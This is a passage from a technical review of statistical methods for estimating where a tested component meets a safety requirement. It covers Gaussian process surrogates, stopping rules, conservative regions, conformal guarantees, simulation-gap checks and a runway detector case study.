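By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the errors are correlated. With 400 conditions and an average score of 0.0001, the sum is 0.04, so all 400 labels are right with probability at least 0.96.

The guarantee weakens if the tester refines the grid and the average score stays the same:

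| Grid | Conditions | Guarantee at an average score of 0.0001 | Average score needed for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.000025 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 0.84 | 0.00000625 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | none | 0.000001 |

The map itself is no worse on the finer grid, but the sum counts neighbouring conditions separately even though they tend to be wrong together. The finer grid also requires fewer extra runs than one might expect from the table, because the tails of a bell curve are thin. A score of 0.000025 requires the mean to be 4.1 standard deviations from the threshold, and a score of 0.000001 requires 4.8, which takes only about 37% more runs. When Ishibashi and colleagues refined the grid for one test function, their procedure stopped only slightly later.

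The choice of τ matters more. Their default formula is

τ = √(σ²ε² / (ε² + Lσ²)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.01/(2N))

where σ² is the variance before any runs, ε² the noise variance, N the number of conditions, and L roughly the number of runs that the tester is willing to spend on a condition that is hard to sort. The main experiments use L = 5. For the invented camera, with σ² = 4, ε² = 1 and N = 400, this gives τ = 1.84. The band then stretches from a satisfaction probability of 0.42 to one of 0.9998.

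Such a wide band is not dangerous in itself, because a condition labelled "above" must still exceed the required level, not just the bottom of the band. But much of the operating domain would fall within the band. For a band from 0.939 to 0.960 (τ = 0.1), the hardest conditions each need as much information as about 1,800 margins provide, though runs at neighbouring conditions supply part of it. A tester with a safety requirement should set τ directly, first working out how much testing it would require.

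In the experiments, the stopping rule was cautious and ended testing only after the F-score had levelled off, on both the test functions and the ingots. With noisy data, it worked only with its own method of choosing tests. Most other acquisition rules failed to trigger it because they usually give a condition low priority once it has been classified with 97.5% confidence, while the stopping rule's sum over 400 conditions requires an average confidence of 99.9975%.

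It can also stop too early. For two complicated test functions, the length scale fitted to the first few results was too long, so the surrogate gave low uncertainty for a map that was wrong. A larger L delays the stop until there are more data, but the theorem doesn't rule out this error, because its probability is calculated under the surrogate and assumes that the kernel is right and the noise is Gaussian.

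The stopping rule has to be adapted for pass/fail data. Letham and colleagues already compute Pr(below h) from the latent function behind the verdicts, using the formula above, and the probability of lying in the band can be computed the same way. The main source of error is the bell-curve approximation, because the stopping rule depends on its extreme tails. Suppose every satisfaction probability at one condition is equally plausible before testing, and the camera then passes all 200 runs. The exact probability that its satisfaction probability is still below 0.95 is 0.95²⁰¹, or about 0.00003. Laplace's method and expectation propagation both give about 0.003, a hundred times as much. In this case the error only delays the stop. Before relying on an adapted rule, testers could try it on verdicts simulated from a made-up map.

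### Confidence in each condition or in the whole region

A common way to draw the acceptable region is to include every condition that is above the required level with at least 95% probability. This limits the risk at each condition separately, so if a region has 200 grid cells, each with a 5% chance of being below the level, 10 of them will be below it on average.

The chance that it contains none depends on how the errors are related. If the 200 cells were independent, it would be about 0.00004. If they were all good or all bad together, it would be 0.95. A surrogate puts the truth somewhere in between, since neighbouring cells share most of their evidence. (Most cells in a real region are also far from the boundary and have a much smaller risk than 5%.)

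Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, control the risk for the region as a whole. A conservative estimate at level 0.95 is the largest region that lies entirely inside the true acceptable region with probability at least 0.95. To keep the search manageable, they consider only regions of the form "every condition whose own probability is at least ρ". One way to find ρ is by simulation:

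1. Draw several thousand complete maps from the surrogate.
2. Pick a value of ρ and form the region.
3. Count the share of maps in which every condition in the region is above the required level.
4. Raise ρ if the share is below 0.95, lower it otherwise, and repeat.

Azzimonti and colleagues instead compute the joint probability by numerical integration over many points. This becomes slow on fine grids, and *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016) gives a faster method. The idea of conservative estimates comes from earlier work by French and Sain and by Bolin and Lindgren.

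In an example with one parameter and ten evaluations, the region with ρ = 0.95 had only an 87% chance of being entirely right. Raising that chance to 95% required ρ = 0.987, which only slightly increased the expected share of the domain wrongly left out, from 16.8% to 18.7%. The region that best matched the expected size of the true one had a 2% chance of being entirely right, so the best estimate of a region can be very unreliable as a safety claim.

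For the invented camera at 15 m/s, again with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, the choice affects the minimum light level as follows:

| What the tester requires | Probability needed at each condition | Minimum light |
|---|---|---|
| More likely acceptable than not | 0.5 | 110 lux |
| 95% confidence in each condition | 0.95 | 290 lux |
| 95% confidence in the region, if ρ is as in the example | 0.987 | 410 lux |
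| 95% confidence in the region, adding up the risks of 200 cells | 0.99975 | 840 lux |

The last row uses Boole's inequality, as the stopping rule does. Accounting for the correlations halves the light the camera needs, but only if the surrogate describes them correctly.

Testers can also choose runs to make the conservative region larger. Azzimonti and colleagues did this for a nuclear storage facility, where the density of the plutonium oxide and the thickness of the water determine whether a chain reaction could start. They began with 15 simulations and added 60 in batches of three, each time choosing those expected to reduce the safe area left out. Over ten starting sets, the median area left out was 27% smaller than with simulations chosen to reduce uncertainty everywhere. Some of the best simulations were far from the boundary, where they confirmed that an apparently safe area was safe.

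### Checking the map with fresh runs

All the probabilities so far come from the surrogate, and surrogates are often overconfident. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, fitted a Gaussian process to 150 noise-free values of a standard test function and tested it on 1,500 new ones. The settings chosen by maximum likelihood gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated uncertainties. They also cite a proof about Gaussian processes that use the squared exponential kernel with a length scale fitted by maximum likelihood. For a large class of functions, regions meant to contain the true function can miss it almost always as data accumulate.

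The check is to draw new conditions at random and count how often the result falls inside the predicted interval. The runs used for fitting can't be used for this. When they have no noise, the surrogate passes exactly through them, so its intervals there are always right. Leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others is better, but it uses the same data for both fitting and checking, which biases the check.

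For a camera with measured margins, the 95% interval for a new run is μ ± 1.96√(Σ + ε²). If the surrogate is calibrated, about 95 of 100 fresh runs at random conditions should fall inside their intervals, and 11 or more would fall outside only about 1% of the time. A finer check uses the probability integral transform, which is the predicted probability of a margin no larger than the one observed. Over many fresh runs, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The intervals are too narrow if the values cluster at both ends and too wide if they cluster in the middle.

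This check works less well for noisy runs than for the noise-free functions that Pion and Vazquez study. Suppose the surrogate gives the invented camera's mean margin a standard deviation of 0.2, but the real errors in that mean are twice as large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the share of new margins inside the 95% interval falls only to 93.7%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 3,000 fresh runs. The check therefore mostly tests the noise model and is a weak test of the mean, which determines where the boundary lies.

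Repeated runs at a few chosen conditions test the mean directly. A hundred margins at one condition determine the mean there to within about 0.2. If the tester records only verdicts and the map correctly predicts a pass probability of 0.97, 8 or more failures in 100 runs would occur about 1% of the time. A tester who checks ten places this way has about a 10% chance of at least one such false alarm. Good places to check are just inside the boundary and far from any earlier run. Testers choose these places because they look doubtful, so the results do not estimate how the camera performs across the region.

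To learn about the whole region, testers can draw conditions from it at random and make one run at each. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this method to check regions that a neural network has declared safe. Applied to the camera, if k of N runs fail, the average failure probability over the region is at most u, with 95% confidence, where u solves

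Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

With no failures, this reduces to the earlier calculation for a single condition, so 59 passes out of 59 support an average of at least 0.95. The calculation doesn't use a surrogate, kernel or noise model.

The 59-run check is cheap, but it rejects many good regions. Larger checks that tolerate a few failures support the same claim and are fairer:

| Fresh runs | Failures allowed | Chance that a region averaging 0.99 passes |
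|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% |

In Lin and Bansal's simulation of three vehicles avoiding each other, allowing some failures lowered the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the region the assurance covered from 0.56 to 0.81 on their volume scale.

Testers have to fix the region and the number of runs before they start. If the average is exactly 0.95, a 59-run check passes about 5% of the time, but a tester who repeats the check after each failure, for up to ten attempts in total, will get a pass 39% of the time. If the tester redraws the region because of the failures, the new region needs a new sample. The claim also holds only for the distribution the sample came from, such as an even spread or the operational profile.

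An average can also hide a bad area, just as a single accuracy figure does. Suppose the camera always meets its contract in nine tenths of the region but only 60% of the time in the remaining tenth. The average is 0.96, so the claim "at least 0.95" is true, and the camera has a 9% chance of passing all 59 runs. To guard against this, the tester could divide the region into ten parts and check each one. For 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.95 in all ten, each part needs 104 runs without a failure, or 1,040 in total. Even then, a part can contain a narrow pocket of failures that the runs miss.

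### Stronger guarantees without trusting the surrogate

A conservative estimate covers every condition in the region but relies on the surrogate. A random sample can check the result without the surrogate, but only on average across the region. Several methods try to learn more from the data without assuming a Gaussian process.

Conformal prediction computes an error score for each of a set of fresh cases and uses a high quantile of these scores as the safety margin for the next case. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Runs chosen by an acquisition rule are not exchangeable with random ones, so the fresh cases must come from a separate random sample. Lin and Bansal apply the method to level sets of a learned function and prove that it is equivalent to counting failures as above, so its guarantee also holds only on average.

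*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for guaranteeing, at a chosen confidence level, that a whole region is right. The method starts with a family of nested regions, from generous to strict. For each past case, which is a complete problem with its own true region, it finds how strict the region had to be to lie entirely inside the true one. It then uses a high quantile of these values for the next case. For 95% confidence, it needs at least 19 past cases. Using it for a camera would require at least 19 comparable cameras with fully known maps, and a reason to regard the new camera as exchangeable with them.

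*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses all available data both to build a design and to certify it, without setting any aside. The algorithm starts with an initial model, finds the data point on which it does worst, adds that point to the training set and retrains. It stops when the model does well enough on all the remaining points. If 20 points out of 4,000 were enough, the other 3,980 have in effect served as a test, and the error bound is low. The bound accounts for the algorithm having picked the 20 itself.

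Finding the worst point requires knowing all the results in advance, whereas active testing aims to avoid making most of the runs. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, replace the unknown error with an estimate, such as closeness to the predicted boundary. A separate random sample of about 100 runs corrects this estimate by conformal prediction. The final bound on the share of misjudged conditions is

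Pick-to-Learn bound + α + tolerance

where the tester chooses α and the tolerance for the conformal step. The bound holds although the algorithm chose its own tests and whether or not the surrogate is right.

They tested it on a simulated drone that tries to overtake another on the way to a gate. The task was to correct a learned map of the starting states from which the drone succeeds safely. They compared it with the method of Lin and Bansal:

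| Parameters varied | α + tolerance | Total bound | Lin and Bansal's lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | about 0.10 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.15 | about 0.17 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The first bound covers both kinds of mistake, while the second covers only unsafe states inside the declared region. The figures in the last column also look better because they come from the best of 80 combinations of sample size and region, with the most runs of any method. Deglurkar and colleagues' method used fewer runs than most of the alternatives. It also balanced including unsafe states against excluding safe ones better, partly because its region could take any shape.

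Still, nearly all of the bound comes from the conformal step, and Pick-to-Learn adds only 0.01 to 0.02. In the two-parameter case, the conformal step used 112 random runs. If the testers had instead set aside 112 random runs until the end and counted the final map's mistakes on them, six or fewer mistakes would have given a bound below 0.10 at the same confidence of about 90%. Active testing clearly helped to draw a better region here, but a fresh random sample would probably have been the better way to certify it.

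The method is also harder to apply to a camera. One simulation of the drone shows whether a starting state is safe, but a single pass or fail from the camera doesn't show whether the satisfaction probability is above 0.95. Telling 0.90 from 0.95 takes 291 runs, so labelling 112 conditions would take over 30,000. The 208-run check needs only one run per condition because it doesn't require labelling each condition as good enough or not.

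## How a map can mislead and how that shows

Fresh runs can show that a map is wrong, but they seldom show why, and the right repair depends on the cause. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that each kind of mismatch between simulation and reality needs its own remedy, so engineers who train robots in simulation should identify the mismatch before they change anything. The same applies to satisfaction maps, since more runs fix only some of their faults.

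### Narrow pockets of failure

Suppose a flaw in the invented camera's exposure control makes it fail in a small patch of the operating domain, around 15 m/s and 320 lux. If the patch fills 1% of the domain and every run inside it fails, the probability that 100 random runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If only half the runs inside it fail, the probability of seeing no failure there in 100 runs rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure there, the tester needs 299 runs in the first case and 598 in the second.

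Spreading the runs evenly over a 10 × 10 grid lowers the chance of missing a round pocket of this size to about 9%, though a long, thin pocket can still lie between two rows.

A single failure isn't enough to reveal the pocket, either. If the camera also fails in 1% of runs elsewhere, 100 runs will produce about one failure anyway, and a surrogate fits one failure among many passes mostly as noise.

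An overlong length scale makes this worse, because the surrogate then gives a low uncertainty for conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose 20 runs at 100 lux have an average margin of 1.6, 20 runs at 1,000 lux have an average of 2.4, and there are no runs in between. With the earlier settings (a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1), the prediction at 320 lux depends on the length scale as follows:

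| Length scale, in tenfold changes of light | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Probability that the camera meets 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Every row uses the same runs. The 0.98 comes from assuming that nothing changes quickly between 100 and 1,000 lux, and a pocket violates that assumption.

*On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) links mismatches between model and function to confidence intervals that miss the truth too often. In the experiments of *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020), a standard Gaussian process with the wrong prior stayed overconfident. A more cautious interval covered the true function throughout when the noise was a quarter of the level the model assumed, but sometimes missed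 it when the noise was four times the assumed level.

It is safer to set the length scale too short than too long. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that its error bounds for the squared exponential kernel stay valid if the chosen length scale does not exceed the true one, though the bounds may be very wide. A tester can cap the length scale at the width of the narrowest pocket worth finding, but with two axes, cutting the scale to one fifth leaves about 25 times as many separate patches to test.

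The warning sign is a failure where the map predicts an almost certain pass. Ten repeats at that condition will usually show whether the map is wrong there. The chance that at least two of the ten fail is 99% if the true failure rate is one half, but only 0.4% if it is 1%. Further runs nearby can then locate the edge of the region where the component fails more often than the map predicts.

### Jumps

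The smoothness theorem for epidemic models does not cover a vehicle whose software switches modes. Suppose the invented vehicle's controller allows braking at up to 8 m/s² when the speed is 20 m/s or less, but only 5 m/s² at higher speeds. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so it jumps from 25 to 40 metres as the speed passes 20 m/s. The camera must then detect obstacles from 15 metres farther away, and its satisfaction probability might drop from 0.99 to 0.60 in one step.

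No speed then has a satisfaction probability of 0.95, but a smooth surrogate still passes through 0.95, at a speed that depends on where the nearest runs are. The map underestimates the probability just below 20 m/s and overestimates it just above, and the overestimate is the dangerous error. Maximum likelihood fitting may also shorten the length scale over the whole domain to match this one sharp drop, which raises the uncertainty everywhere else.

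A jump shows up as prediction errors with opposite signs on the two sides of a line, or as a fitted slope that gets steeper whenever the tester adds runs near it. If the tester knows where the switch is, they can correct this simply by recording the mode in every run and fitting a separate surrogate for each mode.

For jumps in unknown places, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, stop predicting the output and only classify each run as above or below the threshold. Their classifier is a support vector machine, which separates two groups of labelled points with as wide a gap as possible. It computes a decision function

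D(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for each earlier run and the fit determines the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The estimated boundary is where D(x) = 0.

To choose the next runs, the method treats D(x)² as the height of a landscape, so the boundary lies along the floor of a valley. It simulates particles sliding along this floor and collects about 2,000 of their positions. It then picks a batch of five or ten positions that are far from each other and from earlier runs. Simpler rules that pick the points closest to the boundary tend to test the same stretch repeatedly.

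Betti and colleagues compared this with the straddle rule and a Gaussian process on three simulations:

- A ball rolls over ground with two hollows, and three parameters decide which one it ends up in. The straddle rule did well with few runs, but within 250 runs it never reached an F-score of 0.97, which the classifiers did.
- A genetic circuit with four parameters settles into one of two states. With 250 runs, the Gaussian process methods never reached 0.95 from any starting set. The new method was the only one to reach 0.99 in more than a negligible share of the repeats.
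- Water from a broken dam flows over a hill. The output changes steeply with four parameters, and the Gaussian process methods again fell well behind in 200 runs.

On an artificial boundary with many bends, evenly spread runs did best at first, so a tester who expects a complicated boundary should start with a larger initial sample.

All these simulations always give the same result for the same parameters, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy ones to future work. A camera's verdicts are noisy, and a support vector machine trained on single verdicts approximates the line where passes start to outnumber failures, which is a satisfaction probability of 0.5. This does no harm where the probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.99, because the boundaries for 0.5 and 0.95 coincide there. At the braking jump from 0.99 to 0.60, however, passes outnumber failures on both sides, so the classifier would draw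 no line. Counting each failure 19 times as heavily as a pass moves the target to 0.95 in principle, since 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, but nobody has shown how well the method works with such weights.

The method also refines a boundary that the initial runs have already found. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that it has no clear way to find a second, separate region, so it can still miss narrow pockets. Testers who use it should reserve some runs to spread across the whole domain.

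### A parameter left out

Suppose that at one speed and light level the invented camera meets its contract in 99% of runs on dry roads and 80% on wet ones, where reflections cause errors. If the map has no axis for wetness and half the runs are wet, it shows a probability of 0.895. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for dry roads and too high for wet ones.

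Like the earlier average over pale and dark obstacles, it also depends on the mix of conditions. It is 0.971 in a month with 10% wet runs and drops below the required 0.95 when 21% of runs are wet.

Whether the test results can reveal the fault depends on how the tests are organised. If the simulator draws the weather afresh for every run, each run at this condition passes independently with probability 0.895, and no statistical test on the verdicts alone can show that there are two kinds of road. On a test track, the weather usually lasts all day. A dry day then gives about 99 passes in 100 runs and a wet day about 80, whereas a constant probability of 0.895 would give between about 84 and 95 passes on most days.

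Testers can remedy this by logging everything that might matter, even if it isn't an axis, and comparing results within groups. *Physical AI* recommends the same diagnosis when failures cluster on unfamiliar objects, layouts or starting positions. Here, 50 wet and 50 dry runs are usually enough, because the expected difference of 0.19 is over three times its standard error. A tester who compares groups for 20 logged quantities should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% level, so they need to confirm a suspicious difference with new runs.

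Once the effect of wetness is confirmed, the tester adds wetness to the map as a new axis if the vehicle can measure it. Otherwise the tester has to judge the condition by its wet-road figure of 0.80, which rules the condition out.

Grouping only works for things that vary in the data. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, participants warned that simplified simulations may leave out objects or effects that matter on the road. If the simulator's roads are always dry, only real runs can reveal a problem on wet roads.

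### Margins with a second cluster

Maps based on margins can be wrong by orders of magnitude when the margins don't follow a bell curve. Suppose that at one condition 99% of runs have margins around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the remaining 1% have a margin of −0.1 because the camera locks on to a shadow and notices the obstacle too late. The mean is 0.989 and the overall standard deviation is 0.227. A bell curve with these values puts the failure probability at

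Φ(−0.989 / 0.227) ≈ 0.000007

or 7 in a million. The true figure is 1 in 100, about 1,500 times as high. The rare failures hardly affect the mean or the standard deviation, which are all that the bell curve uses.

The bell curve can also overestimate the failure probability. If 95% of margins lie around +1 as before and the other 5% are at +5, because some obstacles are visible from very far away, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.89. The bell curve then gives a failure probability of about 9% for a camera that practically never fails. Capping all margins at a value such as 1.5 removes most of this error without changing which cases count as failures.

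The simplest check is to compare the number of negative margins with the number the surrogate predicts. In 300 runs at the first condition, the bell curve predicts 0.002 failures, but the camera produces three on average. Even one failure would be strong evidence against the model. With only one run per condition, testers can pool the runs from the whole map. They subtract the predicted mean from each margin, divide by the predicted standard deviation, and check whether the lowest values are much lower than a bell curve would produce. But with 50 runs in total, there is a 61% chance that none falls in the bad 1%, in which case the margins look normal.

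One remedy is to go back to verdicts and accept the extra runs. Another is to model the two clusters separately, as in the two-stage model for runs with undefined margins, with one surrogate for how often the camera is misled and another for the margins when it isn't. Quindlen and colleagues announce extensions of their method to non-Gaussian margins and to a spread that varies between conditions, but warn that these need much more complex and sensitive statistics.

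### More axes than the runs can cover

The earlier grid of 400 points grows to 64 million with six axes. A surrogate avoids the grid, but it also becomes less effective as axes are added, because conditions move farther apart. If the length scale is half the length of each axis, two random conditions at a typical distance have a correlation of 0.51 with two axes, 0.14 with six and 0.001 with twenty. With twenty axes, a run provides almost no information about the rest of the map.

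The surrogate then falls back on its starting assumptions nearly everywhere, and the acquisition rule gives almost the same score to every candidate. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with the straddle rule, which did little better than random choice on many of the paper's test problems.

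Their own method concentrates on small boxes, called trust regions, around likely parts of the boundary:

1. Place the boxes around random points. Fit a local Gaussian process in each box and a global one to all the data.
2. Centre each box on the point where its predicted mean is closest to the threshold.
3. Enlarge a box if its range of plausible values is centred on the threshold, and shrink it if the range lies mostly to one side. The default formula multiplies the volume by a factor between about 1.8 and 0.24.
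4. Discard any box that has shrunk to less than half its starting volume. Start a new one outside the existing boxes, where the global straddle score is highest.
5. Test the point with the highest local straddle score in any box, and return to step 2.

At the end, the local models classify the points inside the boxes and the global model classifies all others.

Ngo and colleagues tested the method on two problems with 2 parameters, six with 10 to 200, and two with 1,000. On six of the eight problems with 10 or more parameters, it had the highest F-score averaged over the whole run, ahead of random choice, the straddle rule and a method based on neural networks. The straddle rule scored highest on the problem with 124 parameters, where the good region filled only 3.3% of the domain.

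The best method was not always accurate. Its final F-score was 0.87 with 74 parameters and 0.84 with 200, but only 0.42 on one of the problems with 1,000. In that problem, the good region filled 20% of the domain, so labelling every point "good" would score 0.33.

The theoretical guarantee does not cover points inside the boxes. The boxes take up very little of the domain, but this gap matters for safety because the method puts them where it expects the boundary to be. To make Gaussian processes work with so many parameters, Ngo and colleagues adjust the length scales in a way that assumes a simpler function, which again risks missing narrow pockets. For a camera, it is usually better to screen the parameters first and map only the few that matter most.

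### A simulator that differs from the road

A map made from simulated runs describes how the component performs with a simulated camera. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. One that is harder, or wrong in some other way, raises false alarms. Repeating simulated runs makes the map more precise but doesn't correct either error.

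Research on the gap between simulation and reality rarely measures the pass/fail outcomes that a map needs. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 directly compared simulated and real results, but only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often a human has to take over). Many compared images or sensor readings instead, but a more realistic image may not change what the vehicle does. A small timing error can change whether the vehicle passes when it is close to its braking limit.

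Suppose the invented map came from a simulator that makes dark scenes too clean. On the real road, the camera's latent value is lower by 0.2 for every step on the light scale below full daylight. At 15 m/s, the satisfaction probabilities are then:

| Light | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 0.788 | 0.579 |
| 100 lux | 0.945 | 0.885 |
| 1,000 lux | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| 10,000 lux | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |

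The camera needs about 280 lux at this speed instead of 110. A team that compared the simulator with reality only in daylight would find perfect agreement.

Paired runs can show where simulation shifts the map. For each real run, the tester gives the simulator the same speed, light and obstacle, and records the difference between the real and simulated margins. If the two margins have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n differences is 2(1 − ρ)/n times that of a single margin, compared with 1/n times for the average of n real margins. ρ must therefore be above 0.5 for pairing to estimate the gap more precisely than comparing the real runs with a long-run simulated average.

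With ρ = 0.72 and 25 pairs at each of the four light levels, the tester could estimate how fast the gap grows in the dark with a standard error of 0.067. The true value of 0.2 is three times as large, so 100 pairs would usually reveal the trend. A small surrogate fitted to the differences can then correct the simulated map, with its own uncertainty added:

real mean margin at x = simulated mean margin at x + gap at x

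*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) also treats the gap as a function of the conditions and computes an upper bound on it from data. The data compare a mathematical model with a detailed simulator, so whether the bound holds for physical runs remains an open question.

If the tester records only verdicts, the pairs that disagree are the informative ones. Suppose 100 pairs at 15 m/s and 100 lux give these counts:

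| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 86 | 9 |
| Fails in the simulator | 2 | 3 |

Of the eleven disagreements, nine are false confidence and two are false alarms. If both kinds were equally likely, nine or more would be false confidence about 3% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public collections of paired runs that report all four counts and separate routine cases from those near the pass/fail limit.

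Pairs of real and simulated runs can also make an estimate of the overall success rate more precise. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) take the average score over many simulated runs and add the average difference between real and simulated scores over a few pairs. They tested this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs at a time and hundreds of extra simulations. For one control program, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. With an easier set of starting positions for the second program, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

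Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation by simulating each real trial 20 times from slightly different starting positions and averaging the scores. The same averaging should help with a camera, because a real obstacle is never exactly in its planned position. However, their method corrects a single average, which can still hide a gap that exists only in the dark. They leave concentrating real trials where the gap is large to future work.

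Until such methods exist, testers must choose the conditions for pairs by judgement. Conditions near the predicted boundary come first, because a small shift there changes the verdict. Disagreement between two simulators is another reason to choose a condition. *SimFusion* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which scenarios will end differently in two simulators and concentrates testing on those scenarios. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both simulators may render dark scenes too cleanly.

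Car safety assessors have begun to formalise such checks. A protocol from Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets out validation scenarios and acceptance criteria for manufacturers' simulation models. It also defines "perfect perception" as treating every object in the sensors' idealised field of view as certain to exist. A simulation that assumes this may be good enough for testing the brakes, but it cannot support a map of how often the camera meets its contract, because it leaves out the camera's errors.

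## Results on a runway detector and on robot policies

Most of the experiments so far used formulas, epidemic models or conventional controllers. Fewer studies have mapped a trained network, and the effort each test takes varies enormously between them. A detector in a simulator can process thousands of images unattended, but when testing a robot arm, someone has to put the block back after every attempt.

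### A runway detector on approach

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera. The network marks the runway's corners and draws a box around it, which helps an autonomous aircraft work out its position while landing. A test run fails if the network misses the runway. The network is active only during landing, so the aircraft is on approach in every run.

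The map's two axes are the glide slope (the angle at which the aircraft descends), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The flight simulator X-Plane renders an image for each combination, including some approaches that would be dangerous to fly.

Moss and colleagues also assume an operational profile w(x). In this profile, glide slopes follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Distances follow half a bell curve that peaks at the runway, because the aircraft needs the detector more as it gets closer.

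The surrogate is a Gaussian process, but it avoids the approximations that pass/fail data usually require. It codes a miss as p = 1 − ε and a detection as p = ε, where ε is a small number, and converts both to log-odds:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)) / c

The constant c sets the steepness of the logistic S-curve. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, a miss becomes 4.6 and a detection −4.6. The ordinary formulas for margins then apply to these numbers, and the S-curve turns the predictions back into failure probabilities.

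The kernel is rougher than the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′| / λ)

Two points a tenth of a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.995 under the squared exponential. The surrogate can therefore fit an abrupt boundary between detections and misses.

Each round consists of three tests, one for each of three acquisition rules. In the formulas below, F(x) is the predicted failure probability, s(x) is its uncertainty, and t is the round number.

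1. Explore: test where s(x) · w(x)^(1/(αt)) is largest.
2. Refine the boundary: test where [F(x)(1 − F(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] · w(x)^(1/(αt)) is largest.
3. Sample likely failures: draw a condition at random from the operational profile, restricted to conditions where F(x) + 0.1 s(x) is at least 0.5.

In the second rule, F(1 − F) is the slope of the logistic curve, which is steepest where half the runs fail. The exponent 1/(αt) makes the first two rules give more weight to common conditions early on and treat all conditions nearly equally later. With α = 1, a condition that is 100 times as common as another gets 100 times the weight in the first round, 1.6 times in the tenth and 1.05 times in the hundredth.

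After the last round, the surrogate classifies 250,000 grid points as failing or not, and the overall failure probability is the share of the profile that falls on failing points:

failure probability ≈ Σ w(x) · 1[F(x) ≥ 0.5] / Σ w(x)

After 333 rounds, or 999 images, the method had found 571 failures in several separate regions. It estimated the overall failure probability at 0.0058, and this estimate had settled after just over 400 images. Plain sampling from the operational profile would have produced only about 6 failures in 999 images. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 6 failures runs from 0.002 to 0.013, so plain sampling would have given only a rough estimate of the overall probability and very little information about where failures occur.

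The detector missed the runway in 57% of the tests, but that figure doesn't measure its reliability, because two of the three rules for choosing tests are designed to find failures. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) estimates a controller's success rate directly from its share of safe landings. The paper notes that this requires independently drawn runs, and that adaptively chosen runs would need a different statistical model. A surrogate is one such model, because the result it predicts at each condition doesn't depend on how often the tester chose that condition.

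The 0.0058 also applies to single images. An aircraft passes through many distances as it lands, so the chance of at least one miss could be considerably higher.

### What the three rules contributed

Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so Moss and colleagues measured accuracy on three artificial problems with known answers. All methods used the same surrogate and 999 tests. The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability, as a share of the true value:

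| Problem | Random tests | Regular grid | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region, shaped like the runway detector's | 26% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Two separate squares | 17% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The maps from random tests and from the grid still classified about 99% of conditions correctly. Their errors in the total failure probability were large because the other 1% lay along the boundary, where a thin strip of fairly common conditions can account for much of that probability. On the third problem, a regular grid did almost as well as the three rules.

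They then removed rules one at a time, using the problem with two squares, 90 tests and five repeats:

| Rules used | Relative error | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.044 | 4% |
| Refine the boundary | 0.937 | 41% |
| Sample likely failures | 0.217 | 71% |
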